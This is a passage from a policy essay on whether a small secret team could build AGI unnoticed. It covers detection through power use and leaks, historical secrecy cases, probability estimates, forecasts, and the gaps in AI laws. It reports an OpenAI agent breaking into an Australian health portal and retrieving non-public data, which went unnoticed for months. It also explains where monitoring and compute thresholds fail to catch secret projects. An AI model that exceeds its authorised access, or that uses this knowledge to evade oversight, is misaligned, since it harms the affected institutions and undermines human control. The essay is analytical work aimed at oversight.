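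An electricity supplier can see how much power a customer uses but not what it is for, so an AI project is harder to spot when many other customers use a similar amount. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts, and ten processors use less than a sixth of that.

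The table compares these sizes with the training runs discussed earlier, treating every processor as an H100.

| Processors | Power at the Colossus rate | Time for a brain-lifetime run (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time for GPT-4's run (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 kW | 7.9 years | 158 years | Not realistic |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 1.6 years | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 58 days | Mostly possible if nobody is hiding the site |
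| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | 6 days | Likely |

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take four years on 10,000 processors, so anyone competing with today's frontier models by today's methods needs a site large enough that outsiders can probably find it. But a run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime would take a month on a thousand processors, and the run Byrnes imagines would take 14 hours. If AGI can be built with as little computation as the basement scenario requires, outsiders won't detect the project from satellite images or electricity use.

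Better instruments make little difference to this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes how a training run's power draw rises and falls about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, a sensor clamped around a processor's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The pattern is harder to read from a whole building's meter. With either method, an inspector must already know which building to check.

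Most research on verifying AI agreements isn't meant to catch small teams. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it presents leaving smaller activities alone as an advantage of its methods.

### Investors, colleagues and former staff

Investors can learn about research that satellites can't detect. Nvidia's engineers saw some of Safe Superintelligence's research before Nvidia invested. But investors who like what they see end up owning part of the result, so they have good reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders learn mainly from the size of the investment, from which they can infer that somebody was impressed, but not by what. A self-funded team has no outside investors who might notice its progress.

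People inside the project know the most about it. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These approaches need little new technology, so governments could start on them soon. They are less effective when a project has few members or when its members are loyal.

A simple calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that n people keep it for t years is then

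0.99^(n × t)

If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret each year, five people have about a 90% chance of keeping it for two years. For 24 people, roughly the staff of a small laboratory, the chance is 62%, and for 500 people it is about 0.004%. The 1% is only an illustration, and real people aren't independent, since they choose colleagues they trust and one leak can encourage another. Still, a big project needs far more discipline than a team of five to stay secret for long. A lone researcher has no colleagues or former staff who could talk.

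### What other researchers can infer

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so, according to the Linda Hall Library's biography of him.

Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British, but Stalin's government already had other evidence. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says Soviet intelligence had reported on the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet programme began in late 1942 or early 1943. An archive's note on a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, gives both the scientists and the intelligence reports as reasons.

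Flyorov could infer something from the lack of publications because many well-known scientists in one field had stopped publishing at once. The bomb was also an industrial project with tens of thousands of workers, so spies had many people to approach. Neither applies to a lone researcher who has never published much. A lack of publications is also less informative in AI than it was in nuclear physics, because frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret. Safe Superintelligence has said little about its work since 2024, and outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it had a breakthrough or a run of failures.

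Ideas can stay secret for much longer than industrial projects. In 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed that people could send coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, an idea now called public-key cryptography. Three years later his colleague Clifford Cocks, who had only just joined, found a way to do it after a mentor described the problem to him one afternoon. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that his work then stayed secret for 24 years.

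This is about as close as history comes to the discovery part of the basement story. A few people found an important idea, needed almost no equipment, and told nobody outside. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of GCHQ's work, found and published a version of the same idea a few years later, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By the time GCHQ told its story in 1997, the public had long had the technology. GCHQ was also better placed to keep a secret than most small teams, because its staff handled secrets for a living.

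The mathematician Andrew Wiles had no such institution behind him. He worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, telling almost nobody, before announcing a proof in June 1993. Other mathematicians found a serious gap in it, and he needed another year and the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to repair it. Private work can go unnoticed for years when it needs only thought and paper, but nobody else is there to find the mistakes. An AI researcher has some protection against this, since it is usually obvious when a program doesn't work.

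News of private mathematical work leaked much faster in 2026. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. By 1 September, rumours that somebody had solved famous open problems had reached OpenAI, which set its own agents to work on them. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started.

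Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into AI services, including OpenAI's. They accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this but says that the rumours helped to prompt its attempt. A rival with a large computer may gain a lot just from hearing that a problem has a solution. So if others notice a small team's breakthrough, governments get a chance to respond, but the team can also lose its lead within days, unless its method contains something that the rival can't easily rediscover.

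### Secret work inside a large company

A small group inside a frontier developer already has the chips and electricity, so new work on existing machines adds little for satellites or suppliers to detect. Colleagues are best placed to notice, because they might see that computing time is unaccounted for.

Outsiders saw several signs in 2026 that the best models may not be public. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The same model had produced the Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI was using it by 1 September, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that it was still not public. OpenAI therefore had a head start of nearly three months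 in which it could use the model for its own research.

OpenAI repeatedly announced what the model could do, but outsiders depended on what the company chose to announce. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that people should treat claims about single agents solving problems from one prompt as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems it had failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's count. Experts soon found a significant error that led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts, and fewer than half of the main results came with proofs that a computer could check. Selective releases like this one can make a model look better than it is, and a company that wanted to seem less advanced could release less.

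The same thing happened with Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the theory's existence, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November and published a version in computer code, but not the written proof. A hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the result is weaker than OpenAI claimed, and mentions that within hours of seeing the code, other groups were using AI agents to write and publish explanations of the proof. OpenAI could keep the whole result secret quite easily, but it had much less control over the rest once it had released a part that others could check.

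*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a more extreme version of this possibility, in which AI systems secretly speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. The essay suggests that a company might keep this to itself because it fears theft by a foreign state, a government takeover or a public panic, or because it doesn't want to provoke competitors into racing harder. The company would also have less reason to sell its best model if it could gain more by using that model for research.

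If AI systems do most of the research, far fewer people have to know about it, so the secret might not depend on hundreds of employees keeping quiet. This is the essay's answer to the usual objection that so many people can't keep such a secret. In the calculation above, replacing human researchers with software reduces n. Large investors still want to see customers and revenue, but the company could sell weaker models in the meantime. Most of the visible construction would also come first, and a data centre that serves customers looks much the same as one that runs research agents.

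The essay's cost estimates range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. A commenter doubted that progress would jump so suddenly and expected competition to reduce what any one company could gain. The commenter also pointed out that if only one or two companies were capable of it, governments would know whom to watch. In the basement scenario, by contrast, nobody could draw up such a list. The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but plausible.

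Even an employee who spoke out might not persuade anyone. People have heard so many extravagant claims about AI that they might dismiss a warning that a model "is capable of massively speeding up research" as more hype. The essay suggests that reports of harm a system has already caused might be a little more persuasive. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model doing research on its own or a large amount of internal correspondence, and the essayist became somewhat more optimistic after the discussion.

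The 2026 releases may have made this easier, because an employee who says that an unreleased model can do original mathematics is now describing something the company itself has announced. But the releases also make it harder to say what should cause alarm, since outsiders already know that unreleased models can do remarkable things and have not agreed on when to worry.

### Once a system acts in the world

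The public's last chance to notice comes when the system does something that affects other people. In the most carefully documented case so far, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June and retrieved non-public data.

News of the break-in took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to documents the government later tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.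 The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September.

The government's own systems had not raised an alarm, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, and said it was not very sophisticated. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

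The agent did little that anyone would notice. It read some files and created a small test file, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. A system that moved large sums of money or shut down a hospital would attract attention within hours. But a capable system that benefited from staying unnoticed might not do anything so conspicuous at first. Three months is also longer than Byrnes thinks the whole rise to superintelligence might take. If Greenblatt is right that progress would be more gradual, there would be more time, and probably more incidents, before a system became too powerful to stop.

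OpenAI also found the break-in only because it kept detailed records and later reviewed them. The wider review used about 7,000 processors and was costing more than $500,000 a day. A small private team might not keep such records, and few such teams could afford to search them on that scale. If such a team's system broke into the same portal, the agency might never hear about it from the team.

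## How likely the whole scenario is

Secrecy is only one of four things that a lone researcher or small self-funded team needs. Call the conditions A (a much cheaper approach is within reach), B (the team finds it before the large developers do), C (little compute and work then remain) and D (nobody notices in time). The probability that all four hold is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

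where the bar means "given". This matters a lot for secrecy. Outsiders hear about most large AI projects, so someone who asked how often AI projects go unnoticed would give a low number. But if the other conditions already hold, the project may consist of five people and ten processors, and even a doubter might call secrecy an even bet.

The table uses two sets of numbers invented for illustration, one for a doubter and one for a believer. Nobody in the debate has proposed either set.

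| Condition, given those above it | Doubter | Believer | Believer's number divided by doubter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much cheaper approach is within reach | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| A small team finds it first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Little compute and work remain | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| All four | 0.15% | 22% | about 150 |

The doubter and the believer differ by a combined factor of 35 on finding the approach first and having little left to do, but by only about 4 on the other two conditions, a cheap approach and secrecy. If the doubter accepted the believer's numbers for the first two, the doubter's estimate would rise from 0.15% to about 5%. Accepting the believer's numbers for the other two would raise it only to 0.6%. The debate over whether intelligence has a simple core is therefore about one of the less important numbers.

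Someone who can't decide between the two sets of estimates might average them, but the result depends on the order of the steps. Averaging the numbers for each condition and then multiplying gives 4.3%, whereas averaging the two final answers gives 11%. The second method is better if each set describes a consistent picture of the world, because then someone who is right about one condition is probably right about the others too. By the same reasoning, giving the believer's picture only a 10% chance of being right results in 2.4%, so an answer as low as 0.15% requires near-certainty that the believer is wrong.

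### Two ways to get the multiplication wrong

The whole scenario can be unlikely even if each of its conditions is plausible. Four conditions with an 80% chance each will all hold only 41% of the time, and ten such conditions only 11%. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) discusses the failure to multiply these probabilities as a basic error that people allegedly make.

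The opposite error is to multiply the probabilities of many steps, each set too low, until anything looks impossible. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

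The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong when people estimate a scenario's probability stage by stage. They estimate each stage on its own instead of assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, and even those who know to assume this don't adjust enough for a success they have only imagined. They overlook other ways of reaching the same stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the final estimate just by listing more stages.

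Yudkowsky's worst example was jefftk's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replied that his numbers did assume success at the earlier steps, and that businesses successfully use the same method to estimate how many visitors will become customers. He admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

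Four conditions leave less room for this than ten would, and a lone researcher does need all four. Still, the doubter should reconsider the 0.1 probability that little work remains. That estimate assumes that a cheap approach exists and that a few people have found it before everyone else, and AI projects in general are a poor guide to that situation.

Believers can make a similar mistake in reverse. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that adding up many routes, each with a slightly overstated probability, can make anything look likely. Suppose a thousand small teams are searching independently. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If each has a 0.001% chance, it is 1%. Nobody can tell by intuition whether a team's chance is 0.1% or 0.001%, since both feel "very unlikely, but possible", so we can infer little from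 the number of teams alone.

### A forecast with ten steps

The best-known use of this method on AGI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They entered it in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Their demanding definition required AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, by 2043 at no more than human cost, which they took to be $25 an hour.

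They gave a 60% chance to inventing the right algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, 16% to getting running costs low enough, 60% to building cheap and capable robots, and 46% to producing enough chips and electricity. They also gave a 70% to 95% chance of avoiding delays from each of five causes: regulation, AI itself, wars, pandemics and depressions. The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%.

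Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew the objection and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argued that they had avoided both of the usual errors, because their steps didn't assume any particular technology and they estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, they expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's does.

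In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the main critic called the case "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go right separately. The critic argued that better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and that a clever enough AI can use clumsy robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The chance is one half, but someone who thought all five had to be above average would say 3%. Another participant objected that low running costs and large-scale chip production tend to occur together. The pair agreed, and said they had allowed for this in their numbers.

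The estimate for war caused a similar dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that their 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and that they expected most wars not to cause such a delay. The critic replied that this made war an adjustment to the timetable, not a separate step, and that a fair list would also include things that might speed AI up.

Nobody can know whether the forecast is right until AGI arrives or 2043 ends, but events since 2023 have gone against it. On 26 October 2026, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in November 2030, compared with December 2032 in June. Metaculus uses a different definition, so its dates are only roughly comparable with the 2043 forecast.

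The estimate of running costs now looks particularly weak. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Even at the low end of that range, matching one person would take 250,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, yet 2026 models do some expert work on a tiny fraction of that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that their estimate could be 10,000 times too high or too low. They may still be right about robots, and they had predicted "stunning advancements" that would fall short of their definition of AGI.

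The critic's main objection, the cost of chips, is less damaging to the basement scenario than competition from large developers. A better algorithm can make up for a small team's lack of expensive chips, but it can't make the team first if a large developer has already found it.

### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies to get a starting estimate for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years progress ran ahead of its earlier trend. If a record of 600 units has been rising by two a year and someone reaches 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break obvious.

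AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The trends were not typical, because the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from people who answered requests on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). The group therefore treats 32% as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about 4 of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' standard.

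Neither of the study's two AI cases showed a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often credited with starting the deep-learning boom, was not far ahead of the trend, though the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with.

Sudden progress is therefore uncommon, but it does happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) provides much less evidence about small secret teams, because most of the ten events it describes were large projects and few were secret. The events were an Egyptian pyramid, an enormous ship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. The Manhattan Project was secret, but it cost about $23 billion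 in 2018 dollars.

Individuals did matter. Grace thinks Cyrus Field may have brought forward fast transatlantic messages by years, because he led all five attempts to lay a cable and kept raising money after the failures. She can find little reason for the size of the *Great Eastern* except that the ship's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. But both men worked openly and with other people.

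The superconductor is closest to a laboratory surprise. In 1986, researchers discovered that a ceramic could conduct electricity without resistance at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the limit theory was thought to allow. Once people knew where to look, they soon found better materials. A related material worked above 90 degrees a year later, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

Some jumps also look sudden only from outside. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. Once they could fly the 1,600 miles needed, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ships. A small AI team might make steady progress in the same way and still surprise everyone else.

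The basement scenario may not need what AI Impacts calls a large jump. Patel's figures imply that frontier models take between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 15,000 to 150,000 times as much as Byrnes's guess for AGI. At Genewein's rates of algorithmic progress, the field would take between 5 and 11 years to make an efficiency gain that large. It would be extraordinary for a few people to do this alone, but AI methods improve so quickly that the gain would barely count as a jump. The likelihood of the scenario therefore depends less on how often jumps happen than on who makes them.

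### The race between routes

A small team can be first only if no large developer finishes before it. Suppose that in each year the team has a small chance s of succeeding, that the large developers have a chance d, and that neither changes. The team's chance of ever being first is then close to

s / (s + d)

Suppose s is 0.2% a year. If the large developers have an even chance of building AGI within six and a half years, d is about 11% a year and the team's chance of being first is 1.8%. If they have an even chance within four years, d rises to about 17% and the team's chance falls to 1.1%. The Metaculus medians in June and October 2026 imply roughly these two waits. A few months of faster progress elsewhere would therefore have reduced the team's chance by more than a third without any change in its own work.

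Cheaper computing and better AI assistants raise both s and d. The gains to the team also come late, when somebody else may already have built AGI. But the same gains make catching up easier every year, and a team that is catching up doesn't lose its chance when a rival succeeds. Rapid progress at the frontier therefore makes a small secret team less likely to build the first AGI but more likely to build a later one.

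Byrnes's argument avoids much of this if language models stall. The large developers' present work would then hardly count towards d, and the team would compete only with others looking for a new paradigm. That group is smaller, but it includes the neolabs, and the large developers could join it at any time.

### What forecasters have said

Few published probabilities address whether a small group will build the first AGI, and none of those below covers the whole scenario. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would belong to a government project. The corporate category would include a secretive start-up with six employees. In October 2024, forecasters answering a Metaculus question by MaxR gave a university group a 4% chance of being first.

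Metaculus forecasters have also estimated which organisation will build AGI first. In June 2026, they gave Alphabet 33%, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 22% and "Other" 10.5%. The figure for "Other" is a loose upper bound on the chance of an unknown small team being first, because it also covers every established organisation not listed separately. Only 78 people had made a forecast.

The play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* comes closer. In November 2025, it gave a 0.7% chance to universities, independent researchers and non-profit organisations combined, and 10% to companies it didn't name. But the market is about who *reveals* AGI first, so a team that kept its AGI secret would not count. If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whoever has made the most progress, which favours well-known companies.

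Such forecasts can be unreliable when few people take part. Haiku (2025), in *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?*, asked Metaculus forecasters about an AGI trained for no more than $100,000 on equipment that individuals can buy. Thirteen people put the chance at 5%, while a play-money market with the same title and rules put it at 56%. The rules exclude the cost of earlier experiments and count teams that reproduce an existing AGI, so even a reliable forecast would mostly be about whether others could catch up with the first developer.

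### An estimate, and what would change it

The evidence supports probabilities between the doubter's and the believer's for three of the conditions. The chance that an approach needs little enough computing power might be 0.4, because Byrnes's guess is within the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, though near the bottom. The chance of being first should be no higher than the doubter's 0.1, now that the large developers and dozens of neolabs are searching. The chance of having little left to do might be 0.3, since the history of language models supports Byrnes on labour but not on hardware. For secrecy, 0.7 seems fair for a team that needs only ten processors. These multiply to 0.8%. Allowing a 5% chance that the believer is right about everything raises the total to about 2%. Each number is a judgement, and the result could easily be too high or too low by a factor of five.

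It also assumes that GPT-6 Astra doesn't already count as AGI. If it does, the chance is zero.

Some observations should raise the estimate. The clearest would be a small system, built without a language model's help, that learned many unrelated skills from little data and compute, especially if other groups repeated the result. Others would be a theory of the cortex that worked as a program, a neolab that matched the frontier on a private budget, and several years without improvement in language models despite much larger training runs.

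Other observations should lower the probability of this scenario. A frontier developer might give a language model the ability to learn continuously, or a model might pass Byrnes's billion-dollar test. The neolabs might keep finding, as Safe Superintelligence apparently has, that their ideas need a much bigger computer. An early version of a new paradigm might sell well and attract rivals long before the paradigm was complete.

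How much an observation should change the estimate depends on how much more likely it is under one view than the other. If a result is three times as likely if the believer is right, the 5% probability given to that view rises to about 14%, and the overall estimate roughly doubles to 4%. Small puzzle-solving programs should change the estimate less than that, because both sides expect clever people to keep building them.

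The theory is hard to disprove because it predicts no visible sign until very late. A year without a breakthrough counts only slightly against it, since believers and doubters both expect most years to pass that way. If a believer put the chance of a breakthrough at 5% a year, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence against the view.

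But evidence could refute two of Byrnes's claims. If a large developer built a superintelligence out of language models, that would refute his claim that it can't be done and end any chance of a small team being first. If somebody found the brain's algorithm and it needed a huge cluster, that would refute his guess about hardware. Believers could explain away either result by raising the standard for AGI or by saying that a simpler method remains undiscovered, so it would help if they wrote down in advance which result would change their minds, and by what date. Doubters should do the same, because only a small team's success would certainly refute them, and by then it may be too late to act.

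## Which laws and proposals would reach a small team

A roughly 2% chance that a small secret team builds the first AGI is reason enough for legislators to care. But none of the main AI laws passed by December 2026 would impose duties on a team with ten processors. These laws apply to developers that use a very large amount of compute, and the heaviest duties in the American laws also depend on revenue.

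### What the laws cover

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. The lowest of the main thresholds is in the European Union's AI Act, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Ten H100s would take about 79 years to reach the threshold. The training run that Byrnes imagines would use 1/500 of that compute, which is also below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

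The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do or how many people use it. In principle, this could catch a powerful model trained with relatively little compute. But the Commission would have to know about the model, and the Act doesn't cover research and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, which a secretive team may never do.

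California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broad general model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, whose revenue, including that of companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments for frontier models it uses internally.

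A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about a frontier model when it releases one, report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. But the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory of thirty people with no revenue could spend $140 million renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and face no such penalty for failing to report an incident.

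The law also doesn't seem to cover a team that downloads a huge open-weight model and modifies it. Fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tests and applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It defines a "person" to include an individual or a group acting together, so a lone researcher could be a frontier developer, but only by using 10²⁶ operations. The law exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

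Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors. The audit requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also set the compute threshold at 10²⁶.

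The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no government-appointed auditor. The accord refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but only six companies have made the commitment. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review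 of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

| Rule | Ten processors | Funded laboratory of thirty people | Small group inside a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | If it puts a model on the EU market; most duties only above 10²⁵ FLOP or if designated | Covers the company's marketed models, but generally not earlier research |
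| California SB 53 | No | Light duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties above 10²⁶ FLOP; whistleblower protection also for smaller models |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Light duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties above 10²⁶ FLOP; no whistleblower protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Light duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, no audit | Full duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | No | Only if it chooses to join | Voluntary controls if the company signed |

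These laws may not cover a small group's model, even inside a frontier developer, because the thresholds apply to each model separately. A model trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP is not a frontier model even if OpenAI trains it, so the California law does not require the company to include it in its risk assessments.

California's whistleblower rules are broader. They cover reports of catastrophic risk from a general model of any size that a frontier developer is working on, so the company could not lawfully punish a safety employee for telling the state's Attorney General about a small but alarming project. However, this special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Others in the group would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Lawyers could also argue over whether a brain-like system that learned from experience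 was "trained on a broad data set", as the law's definition of such a model requires.

### What Congress might add

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The most relevant bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, one of its sponsors proposed that it should leave stricter state laws in force. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

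Other proposals are more sweeping. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bipartisan support for ideas that include compulsory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. A ban based on what a system can do, rather than on how much compute it took to train, would apply to a lone researcher as much as to Google, but somebody would still have to find the researcher. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Those controls would not stop an American team from buying ten chips at home.

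### Why legislators spared small developers

Legislators deliberately left small developers out of SB 53. They wrote in the bill's findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be necessary.

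Lobbying also changed the bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's supporters responded to opponents by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

Thresholds are also practical. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Planned compute and last year's revenue meet both criteria fairly well, while a model's eventual danger meets them poorly because often even its developer doesn't know it in advance.

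Compute is a reasonable stand-in for danger as long as the most capable models are the ones that took the most compute. Revenue is a worse one, since a laboratory can do dangerous research for years without selling anything. If Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, neither measure would identify the dangerous project.

California would have to cut its threshold by a factor of 5,000 to cover a training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP. The law would then apply to anyone who spent about $28,000 on training a general model, including many university groups and start-ups. Officials would receive many reports about harmless projects, and a team that wanted to stay secret could choose not to file one.

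### Limits on hardware

Governments could limit the hardware that people use to train models instead of regulating the models themselves. Barnett discusses two such limits. One caps the number of operations a developer may use in a given period, for example at 10²¹ FLOP per month. The other caps the speed of the hardware a developer may own or use, for example at the equivalent of five H100s. Regulators could enforce the speed limit with a central chip register and technology that confirms where each chip is.

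Byrnes's imagined run would take twenty months under the monthly cap and about four months on five H100s, so the caps would slow a small team but not stop it. Barnett mentions the option of releasing each month's allowance only after an inspector has checked how the developer used the last one. This would make the caps more effective, but inspectors would have to visit every user of a few chips, most of whom would be doing ordinary science or business. If one gaming processor is enough, as Byrnes believes, the register would have to include tens of millions of gamers.

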